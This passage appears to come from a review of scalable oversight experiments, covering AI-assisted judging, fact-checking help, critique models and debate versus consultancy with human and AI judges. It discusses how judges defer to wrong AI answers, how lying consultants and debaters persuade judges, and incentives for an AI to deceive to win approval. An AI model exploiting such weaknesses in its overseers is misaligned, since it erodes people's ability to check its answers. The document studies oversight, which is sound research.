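Participants gave a probability before and after the chat, so we can measure how far each judge moved on each question. When the model was right, people moved towards its answer by an average of 1.51 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), enough to go from 50% to 82%. When it was wrong, they still moved towards its answer by 0.80, enough to go from 50% to 69%. The model's help therefore corrected many errors on the three questions and amplified errors on the fourth by making people surer of something false.

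Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, and the preregistered test found no significant benefit. But they moved less towards the model's answer, and in an exploratory analysis they were more accurate when the model was wrong, as Kenton and colleagues had found with AI judges in open debate. This is promising, but it deserves less weight than a result the researchers had predicted. These participants also did worse on a score that penalises probability placed on the wrong answer (0.376 against 0.329; lower is better). Both results can hold because someone who relies heavily on a model that is usually right will get a good average score but will be confidently wrong whenever the model is wrong.

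The version published at AAAI 2026 shortens this study to a preliminary experiment and reports only the overall comparison. It omits the split between right and wrong answers, which is more informative.

### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first study spent about seven minutes on each question and could consult only the model they were judging. In the second study, which gave people better conditions, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read an answer with reasons by a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and gave a second probability. They then researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a third. Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up, such as the exact meaning of each verb in a Lojban sentence. GPT-4 was right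 on 36 of the 48 questions.

The suggestions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time and people who didn't were right 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups again scored just below the 75% they would have reached by trusting GPT-4 on everything.

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people do the research without seeing any AI answer, and this group scored 73% too. It is too small to prove much, but its scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Its two best members scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and its two worst scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing the AI's answer moves both good and bad researchers' scores closer to the AI's own. If so, it would also make judges' mistakes more alike, and a panel of such judges would gain less from voting.

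Most worryingly, participants in both groups became, on average, more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence in wrong answers rose again after they did their own research, although these were the questions where research mattered most. They could partly tell the difference, since the factor by which their odds rose was about twice as large for right answers as for wrong ones.

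Becoming surer of a wrong answer isn't always irrational. If a careful search turns up nothing against a claim, the claim deserves a little more trust, even if it later proves false. But this can't by itself explain a rise in average confidence across all the wrong answers. Suppose a judge starts by giving each GPT-4 answer a 75% chance of being right. Suppose too that research exposes one in five of the wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. When the search finds nothing, the judge's confidence should rise only to

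0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 0.79.

The search exposes one in five wrong answers, and confidence in those should fall to zero. Average confidence across all the wrong answers should therefore drop from 75% to 63%, but in the experiment it went up.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and suggest that people may have taken any support for part of the AI's answer as a reason to believe all of it. Some participants' notes fit this explanation. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and decided it must be correct. Another struggled to understand the question and wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

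The second note sounds more like simple deference. I assumed in my calculation that people trusted GPT-4 as much as they should from the start. Someone who was only half persuaded at first, and gave in after 20 fruitless minutes, would also become more confident without having misread any evidence. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because no group saw the answer and then waited without doing research. For an overseer, the result is similar either way, because the time spent checking has made a wrong answer look better supported.

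The suggestions may have failed because they were poor. Experts reviewed the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A model that has misunderstood a question is unlikely to be able to show people where it went wrong. People who received the suggestions moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as everyone else but moved less towards its right answers, so the suggestions slightly reduced their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

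Low motivation seems to explain at most part of the problem. In the first wave of 67 participants, people with suggestions did significantly worse than people without them (72% and 74%). This difference disappeared in the second wave of 39, when the researchers offered $15 for each right answer and more flexible timing, but confidence in wrong answers still rose. Bowman and colleagues had cited evidence that people work better with an AI if they attempt a question before seeing its answer. Everyone in this experiment gave a probability first, but that didn't prevent the problem.

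Both GPT models are now more than three years old, and current models would make fewer mistakes on questions like these. We can't tell from these experiments whether people would catch a larger share of the mistakes that remain. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple protocols, on questions with two options, and think their null results are weak evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

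A judge often knows or can guess what the model has said, and a better protocol wouldn't automatically remove the bias this can create. Someone deciding whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to be aligned with human goals has probably seen it be right about many other things, and may be inclined to believe it before any debate or critique begins. Recchia and colleagues therefore suggest that future experiments show judges the model's answer first, to test whether a protocol can overcome this bias.

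### When the better partner is the AI

It isn't unusual for people with AI help to do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experimental studies published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise the findings, human-AI combinations did significantly worse on average than the better partner alone. Compared with that partner, they tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating things. The combination usually did worse than the AI when the AI was the better partner, but better than either alone when the human was.

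This is a demanding comparison, because a team can do worse than its better member and still do far better than the person alone, as the people who chatted with GPT-3.5 did. The analysis also found no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022 and 2023. Still, the pattern is a concern for scalable oversight, which is meant to supervise AI systems that are better than their judges. One response is to find the cases where people still do better than the AI and ask them only about those.

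Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this with fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini model. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotes, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict, which was right 87.7% of the time. Individual human raters, recruited online without a test of their fact-checking ability, were right 75.1% of the time.

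The share of runs that agreed was used to measure the AI's confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided raters. Letting people decide these sentences and the AI decide the rest raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%.

### Evidence or verdicts

Jain and colleagues then tested whether AI help could further improve people's performance on the 280 difficult sentences. They gave each of nine forms of help to a separate group of about 70 raters, and had another group work alone. The groups with help saw different parts of the fact-checker's report. One group saw two reports arguing for opposite verdicts, as in a single-turn debate.

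The researchers also separated the sentences where the AI's verdict was right from those where it was wrong, so that an overall gain couldn't hide a loss where the AI was wrong. Bridgers had described this danger in *Scalable Oversight* (2024), a talk given before the team had results to share. The table shows the main comparisons, with "no clear change" where the difference from unaided raters wasn't statistically significant.

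| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Overall verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Worse |
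| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Worse |
| Two reports for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3%. They made raters more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. These raters never saw the AI's verdicts, but if we count a rating that matches the verdict as accepting it, their sensitivity (how well they told correct verdicts from wrong ones) was about 0.85 without help and 1.18 with evidence.

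The fuller report mostly made people more likely to agree with the AI. Reasoning and verdicts together raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right but didn't raise it significantly overall, which implies a loss of something like 15 to 20 points when the AI was wrong. Raters had read several warnings that the report could mislead them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, describes the same risk, that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, leaving little point in having a rater.

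When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict with a confidence score did significantly worse than unaided raters, while those who saw the verdict alone did not. The scores were fairly accurate, so a low one should have led raters to rely on the AI less. Raters who saw two opposing reports didn't over-rely on the AI, but the reports didn't help them when it was right either. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored the reports. Two reports make a very short debate, so this result doesn't show what a longer exchange could do.

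When evidence helped raters avoid the AI's wrong conclusion, the evidence itself may have been good. The quotes came word for word from real web pages, and the fact-checker could reach a wrong verdict from good quotes. Jain and colleagues classified cases by whether the verdict was right, without checking whether the evidence was sound. An assistant that selected misleading quotes would be a harder test, and it is the one that matters if we're worried about a model trying to win approval.

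With more ratings per sentence, a majority vote of raters with evidence was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when these raters decided the difficult cases and the AI decided the rest. This is higher than the accuracy from deferring to the AI on everything, which neither of the protocols tested by Recchia and colleagues exceeded. When unaided raters decided the difficult cases, overall accuracy was 89.3%. Some of the difference may come from practice, because the unaided ratings dated from the first wave and many people in the pool had done more fact-checking since.

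Under this scheme, no person would see most of the remaining mistakes. The AI was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences it decided alone, which leaves around 125 errors, compared with about 43 among the 280 that people decided. Low confidence is a good guide to where human judgment can help, but it doesn't flag the errors the AI makes confidently, which are the ones we most need someone to notice.

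The benefit of showing evidence didn't last either. In a later wave, unaided raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the difficult sentences, evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full report with verdicts and confidence now made raters worse overall. It reduced the odds of a correct rating by about 27%, enough to take a rater from 75% to 69%. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice. Raters who had become better at the task stood to lose more accuracy by following an AI that was right only 60% of the time.

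### Critiques and invented flaws

An AI's critique should be safer to rely on than its verdict, because a critique points to something specific the judge can check. Early work, such as Saunders and colleagues' experiments with summaries, mainly measured how many more flaws people reported when they had critiques. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a model that finds bugs in code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but teams of people and CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

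Jain and colleagues also mention a trade-off that McAleese and colleagues described between comprehensiveness and hallucination, so a critic that reports more real bugs may also invent more. This matters most when real flaws are rare. Suppose 20 programs out of 100 contain a bug, and a critic reports 80% of the real bugs but also invents bugs in 20% of the sound programs. It will object to 16 programs with bugs and 16 without. A judge who believes every objection will catch most of the bugs, but half the programs they reject will be sound. The critic has helped only if the judge can tell real bugs from invented ones, and counting the flaws that people report doesn't test this.

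Accuracy can also overstate how well judges notice errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that most oversight experiments check only whether the judge reached the right verdict. A judge who rejects a flawed answer because of an error that isn't there still counts as correct. To allow a stricter test, the paper provides solutions to hard problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with the actual errors identified or confirmed by experts. Part of the programming data contains arguments that rightly call a program wrong but misidentify what is wrong with it. The paper uses these materials to test AI critics, and it would be valuable to test people with AI help in the same way. If many of their correct rejections rested on invented flaws, we should expect their accuracy to fall on harder problems.

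The chat and fact-checking experiments also used whatever mistakes the models happened to make. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation will concentrate AI mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that these mistakes often won't resemble human ones. The paper doesn't measure either effect, but if it is right, people who caught about a fifth of GPT-3.5's ordinary mistakes by questioning it should expect to catch a smaller share of the mistakes made by a model whose training has removed the ones they know how to find.

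## Does debate correct judges who start from a false belief?

When people check an AI's answer by chatting with it or reading its report, usually nobody argues the other side. Debate adds an opponent that tries to expose mistakes, so it should be especially useful when the judge already believes something false. Two studies tested this by asking people for an answer before and after a debate, which lets us track those who began wrong separately from those who began right. In both studies, debate corrected between a third and a half of the wrong answers. Consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned side, corrected about as many, but it led far more people to abandon right answers.

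### Believers and sceptics judge COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people hold strong views. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. These 68 people judged whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a pool of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

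GPT-4o played every debater and consultant. In a debate, two copies argued over three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false, and the judge could question either. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. The researchers gave the AIs both reliable web pages and misinformation so that each side had something to quote, but the judges couldn't look at the sources. Each session took about 11 minutes, and there were 448 sessions of each kind.

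Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges improved from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptics improved with both, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges and 5 points for sceptics, though the smaller lead could be due to chance. In a regression that allowed for repeated answers by the same person, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much debate helped (p = 0.13).

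We learn little about false beliefs from comparing these groups, though, because the sceptics began almost as accurate as everyone else. A general view of the pandemic isn't enough to judge most of these claims correctly, and someone who trusts masks might wrongly reject the claim about cloth ones. Dividing the sessions by whether the judge's first answer was right is more informative.

Debate's lead over consultancy comes almost entirely from judges keeping answers that were already right. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of all debate sessions and 22.9% of all consultancy sessions. Among sessions they began with the right answer, they lost it in 13% of debates and 36% of consultancies. Among sessions they began with the wrong answer, they corrected it about equally often, in 43% of debates and 42% of consultancies. The sceptics' results were similar. They lost 17% of right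 answers in debate and 25% in consultancy, and corrected 46% of wrong answers in debate and 49% in consultancy.

Debate also worked least well on judges who were most confident in a wrong answer. It corrected 62% of those who began with confidence below 40 out of 100 and 33% of those who began above 70. Consultancy corrected 42% of the more confident group, but the difference from debate isn't statistically significant.

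### When the consultant agrees with the judge's error

The consultancy sessions show what happens when an AI supports a mistake the judge has already made. The table gives the share of sessions in which the judge ended with the right answer.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | All judges | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 49% | 39% | 61% |
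| Wrong | The right answer | 75% | 78% | 72% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 19% | 9% | 28% |

In 90 sessions, the consultant argued for the false belief the judge already held, and the judge gave it up in only 17. Mainstream judges gave it up in 4 of 43 sessions, although they could question the consultant in every round.

Confidence also rose among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the session, by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate. In 39 of the 48 such consultancy sessions, the consultant had argued for the judge's mistaken view. The rise in confidence is error amplification, even though the judges' verdicts didn't change.

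Rahman and colleagues also write that disagreement often makes judges resist the consultant. The breakdown doesn't support this very well, because judges ended on the consultant's side in 60% of the sessions where the consultant contradicted their first answer. Accuracy fell in these sessions mainly because the judges' first answers were more often right than wrong, so most of the consultants who contradicted them were arguing for a wrong answer.

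Overall, judges sided with truthful consultants in 84% of sessions and with lying ones in 63%. The rates were almost the same in Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment, at 82% and 62%. The two studies used different models, subjects and instructions, so some of this agreement must be chance, but in both, people usually accepted what a lone AI told them.

A lone truthful consultant corrected 75% of the errors it argued against, compared with 45% for debate. In a debate, another AI argues for the judge's error, which seems to make the truthful argument much less persuasive. But overseers can't simply choose a truthful consultant, because if they knew which AI was telling the truth, they wouldn't need an oversight protocol.

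Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives an answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

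The study's design may make debate look somewhat better than it is. All 68 people did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments. They didn't know much more about the claims, since their first answers were only about two points more accurate.

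### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each person only one session. They also chose topics that most people have weak opinions about, such as mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and the 3D printing of organs. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and consultants. Debate judges read a finished debate of three short turns per side, while consultancy judges could question the consultant.

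People first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Each debater had to argue from the general statement that matched its specific one. So the AI defending the false statement had to claim that reliable supersonic airliners didn't exist, while its opponent could point to Concorde.

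Debate raised accuracy on the specific statements from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while accuracy with consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. With debate, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with the true general belief and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the false one. With consultancy, it fell from 60.4% to 58.3% and from 37.5% to 34.4% in the same two groups. People with the false general belief gained most from debate, but they still scored below the 50% expected from guessing. None of the changes within these smaller groups is significant after correction for multiple tests.

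Dividing people by their first specific answer gives the same pattern as the COVID-19 study.

| Study and protocol | Began right, ended wrong | Began wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Unfamiliar science, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

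More than half of the headline 16-point improvement could have come from guessing, because the debate group happened to begin below chance. If all 92 people had forgotten their first answer and tossed a coin, accuracy would have risen to about 50%. The group's final score of 53 right answers out of 92 is also consistent with chance (95% confidence interval about 47% to 67%), and it isn't statistically distinguishable from the consultancy group's 39 out of 80.

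Of the 23 people who changed their answer after a debate, 19 switched to the correct one. People who started with the wrong answer were more than three times as likely to switch as people who started with the right one. After consultancy, the two groups were about equally likely to switch, as we would expect if the consultant's side influenced people whether or not it was correct.

In the same study, another 232 people read a debate and answered again before a group discussion. Up to the discussion, they had done the same task as the original 92. Together, the 324 people were right 48.5% of the time before the debate and 58.6% after it. They began close to chance, and guessing would produce a final score that far from 50% only about once in 500 times. Debate corrected 35% of their wrong answers and turned 16% of their right answers wrong. The 10-point gap between debate and consultancy could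 still be luck, because the consultancy group had only 80 people.

Debate seems to move people about 10 points towards the truth on these topics. This effect is modest, given that a debater can cite examples such as Concorde.

Consultancy raised average confidence from 57.4 to 73.4 out of 100 without improving accuracy. People with the false general belief ended with an average confidence of 74.4, although about two thirds of their answers were wrong. Debate raised confidence by less, from 58.2 to 67.9. After a debate, verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all the verdicts in that analysis. An overseer could therefore send low-confidence verdicts elsewhere, although only a minority of verdicts would remain at the higher thresholds.

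Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction spreads to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. For example, someone who learns that Concorde flew passengers should find it easier to say whether a later accident involved a commercial supersonic flight. These people were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered the question under debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the score isn't significantly above chance, and the uncertainty range for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the benefit may not transfer at all or may transfer fully.

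The questions were also simple. The false statements usually conflicted with a single well-known fact, and no domain experts checked the statements. The debates were only a few hundred words long, so they don't test what happens when a judge can't follow a long argument.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

In both studies, the most impressive comparison is between debate and consultancy, but Kenton and colleagues conceded that it makes debate look better than it is. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the problem comes from using the judge's accuracy as the measure. Under consultancy, accuracy depends on how often the AI chooses to lie. Experimenters have to assume a rate, and the usual rate of one half is arbitrary.

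Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares the reward for telling the truth with the reward for lying:

agent score difference = log T − log L.

T is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after hearing an AI argue for it. L is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after hearing an AI argue for that one. T and L come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to one. If T is 0.8 and L is 0.6, then log T − log L is about 0.29. An AI whose reward is the logarithm of the judge's belief in its answer would get 0.29 more reward for telling the truth than for lying. If the difference were zero, the AI would get the same reward either way, and if it were negative, it would get more for lying.

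In a debate where both sides speak at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript whichever AI we are scoring, so L is 1 − T. For a judge with no help, the AI earns more by agreeing with whatever the judge already thinks, and L is again 1 − T. We can therefore directly compare debate, consultancy and no help.

The COVID-19 results give a rough example, if we treat the share of sessions in which judges believed an AI as the probability of belief. The shares for consultants were 84% and 63%, which also give about 0.29. The judges' first answers in those sessions give 0.46, so consultancy rewarded honesty less than leaving the judges alone. For debate, the figure rises from 0.54 for the judges' first answers to 0.85 after the debate. This increase is the fair measure of debate's benefit, and it is substantial, though much smaller than debate's lead over consultancy.

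Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found the same ranking in a small experiment with an AI judge. GPT-4o mini judged 100 school mathematics problems, with stronger models arguing for the right answer or a plausible wrong one. For these results, the researchers replaced the logarithm with a squared penalty, which makes the score exactly twice T − L. Halving their scores therefore gives the gap between the judge's belief in a truthful AI and in a lying one:

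- 0.62 with no help
- 0.61 after a single argument from one AI
- 0.14 to 0.18 with consultancy
- 0.68 to 0.71 with debate

Debate beat consultancy mostly because consultancy did so badly. Debate raised the judge's average belief in the right answer from about 81% with no help to about 85%. The researchers suggest that questioning the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate, since a single argument without questions did far less harm. But the instructions also differed, and only the consultants were told in their prompt that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct.

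Even if judges do better with debate than with no help, that doesn't show that the debaters' replies to each other matter, because hearing both sides might be enough. In signal detection terms, the COVID-19 judges had a sensitivity of about 0.67 to whether a consultant was telling the truth. Someone who heard two separate arguments with that sensitivity and chose the more convincing one would be right about 68% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the debate judges. This calculation overstates what a simple comparison could achieve, because it counts the judge's prior knowledge twice, so the replies may have contributed something. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no clear benefit from four turns of debate over two, but their debates were about school mathematics, which may leave little to argue about after the opening statements.

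The agent score difference is an average, so it can be positive overall but negative on an important class of questions. Among people who began wrong, the truthful debater won 45% of the COVID-19 debates and 35% of the science debates in the larger sample, which gives scores of about −0.2 and −0.6. If different people begin wrong on different questions, those who begin right will usually outweigh them on each question, and an AI will still score higher by being honest. But an AI would score higher by defending an error if most people begin with that error on the same question. Debate weakens the shared error, but on these figures it doesn't reverse the AI's incentive to defend it.

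### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Both research teams also tested AI judges. These judges can usually answer published factual questions correctly, so the researchers had to give them false beliefs, most often by stating the beliefs in the judges' instructions.

Carro and colleagues found that debate moved the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, further towards the belief it had been assigned. Results with other models were mixed. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate.

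| AI judge | Assigned the true belief | Assigned the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Claude's changes in this test are small enough to be due to chance, but they went in the same direction in the researchers' other experiments with Claude. When the judge answered a related question instead of the one under debate, accuracy rose by 8 points with the true belief and fell by 9 with the false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% for judges with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% for those with the false one, as if the judge were deferring to the consultant.

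With debate, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and Claude's overall accuracy went from 52.3% to 50.8%.

It isn't clear that these judges believed anything. Carro and colleagues instructed them to respond authentically from an assigned view and to base their verdicts on that view and the debate, without using general knowledge. The judges could change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. But a model that kept the false view may just have been following the prompt, as the researchers acknowledge. The result is therefore stronger as a warning about prompting AI judges to take a point of view than as evidence about how a mistaken judge responds to argument.

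AI judges without an assigned belief didn't reliably benefit from debate either. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Small models also tended to pick whichever argument came first. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. A judge that already knows most of the answers can gain less accuracy from a debate than a person who starts near 50%, and can lose more.

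In the COVID-19 study, AI judges with human profiles were right more often than the human judges. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, background, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each human judge. These AI judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the judge's profile, and after 77.3% when they didn't. The human judges were right after 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a profile after 69.8%. The researchers conclude that AI judges with human-like profiles could help supervise advanced AI.

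After debates, the profiles made GPT-4o more accurate but gave it only a slight tendency to make the same mistakes as the corresponding person. The AI judges with profiles agreed with those people on 66% of verdicts, but two judges with their accuracy would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. A debate protocol that works with such judges could therefore still fail with the people they are supposed to represent. In consultancy, the profiles did bring GPT-4o closer to the people, raising agreement from 52% to 65%.

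### Voting, discussion and diversity

Even if debate leaves many individual judges with a false belief, a panel of them might reach the correct verdict. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority verdict was correct in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised the final figure to 65.3%, the highest in the human experiments.

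Voting helped about as much as it would if the judges were independent. Three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time produce a right majority about 63% of the time. The majority's accuracy depended heavily on the members' general beliefs. When most members held the true belief, the majority was right 83.3% of the time after the debate. When most held the false one, the majority was right 19.4% of the time before the debate and 41.7% after it, so it was still wrong more often than right.

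Discussing the debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy, but it made them more confident. In groups of two to four people, accuracy was 63.0% after reading the debate and 62.2% after talking about it for a few minutes, while confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. When people instead discussed the debate individually with two AI models that argued for opposite sides, their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance, and their confidence rose again.

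The researchers built the AI panels so that either the true or the false belief had a majority of one. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a vote after the debate was right 95.5% of the time when the true belief had the majority and 12.1% of the time when the false belief did. Going from three copies to seven made no significant difference.

Making the copies discuss the debate until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Much of the fall could be because about 4% of these panels never agreed and the researchers counted them as wrong. Some of it may also be because the copies talked each other into mistakes. There is stronger evidence that judges conform to the majority. Even when the panel didn't have to agree, judges in the minority switched 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority.

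In panels of three Claude copies, lone judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while lone judges with the false belief adopted it 18% of the time. This is the reverse of what one might expect, but the difference isn't statistically significant, so it's weak evidence that false positions are more persuasive.

Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the seven judges came from five different models and had different demographic profiles. With seven copies of Claude, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the diverse panels, minority judges with the false belief adopted the right answer 28% of the time, while those with the true belief abandoned it only 11% of the time.

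The experiment changed the models and the profiles together, so we can't tell which of them helped. Before any debate, the diverse panels were also at 61% and the Claude panels at 51%, although both had the same mix of assigned beliefs. Some of the diverse judges evidently didn't adopt the false belief in their instructions, and discussion may have helped others return to what they already knew. People who are wrong about an unfamiliar subject have no such knowledge, so a diverse human panel might gain less from discussion.

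## Can debaters win by exploiting a judge's cognitive biases?

A debater earns its reward by winning, whether by making a sound point or by exploiting a bias in the judge. Supporters of debate expect debaters to try both. They hope that persuasive skill helps the truthful side more than the lying side, so that verdicts improve as debaters get stronger. If skill helps both sides equally, stronger debaters won't improve verdicts, and a debater may win by arguing better rather than by having the better answer.

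Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, put this into numbers with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. They gave each AI debater one rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. Let G be the first rating minus the second. When two copies of the same model debate, their formula implies that the judge picks the right answer with probability

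P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−G/400)).

This gives a P of 50% if G is 0, 64% if G is 100, and 76% if G is 200. A model that gains 300 points on both ratings becomes far more persuasive, but P stays the same. If G starts at 100 and the truthful rating gains 300 points while the lying rating gains 200, P rises from 64% to 76%.

A review of research on AI persuasion, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), gives reasons to expect either outcome. More persuasive models might find the best arguments for positions that are sound but unintuitive. But if a model can persuade people both for and against the same claim, its persuasive power can't depend on whether the claim is true. The second argument is too strong, because a model can persuade in both directions and still succeed more often with the truth, as the consultants in the COVID-19 study did. The size of G matters, as does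 whether it grows or shrinks as models improve.

### Early debates with human judges

The first results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read science-fiction stories and argue for a right or wrong answer to a question about each one. Writers could add up to three quotes from the story, and earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and any quotes and arguments they were given. They did best when they saw the quotes without the arguments. In a later survey, a quarter of the judges who replied said they mistrusted the arguments. Judges who said they had read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they had ignored them.

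The researchers suspected the format was the problem because neither writer could respond to the other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. People still did about as well without arguments as with them.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* got a positive result by using more skilled debaters and giving judges more time. Most of its 19 participants had competitive debating experience. The judges couldn't read the story, but they could ask questions, see quotes that the software had checked against the text, and continue for as many rounds as they wanted. They were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04).

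The researchers also had GPT-4 play the debaters and consultants, which allows a rough comparison between weak and strong persuaders. With GPT-4, judges were right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Judges seemed to do better in debates and worse in consultancies when skilled people replaced GPT-4, though either difference could be due to chance. The clearest difference was that human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

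The judges reached a wrong verdict in about 24 of the human debates, and the researchers looked for the causes of each, sometimes finding several. Rhetoric and style misled the judge in only 8% of these debates. But in 29% the dishonest debater appealed to the judge's false intuition, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. More skilled debaters would fix this last problem, but they could also make better use of false intuitions when arguing dishonestly. The researchers acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

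### Stronger debaters and stronger consultants

Khan and colleagues used the same kind of questions, but AI models did all the arguing. Their 21 human judges, who had practised for weeks, did well with debate.

| Who argued and who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People argued, people judged (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*) | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 argued, people judged (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*) | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
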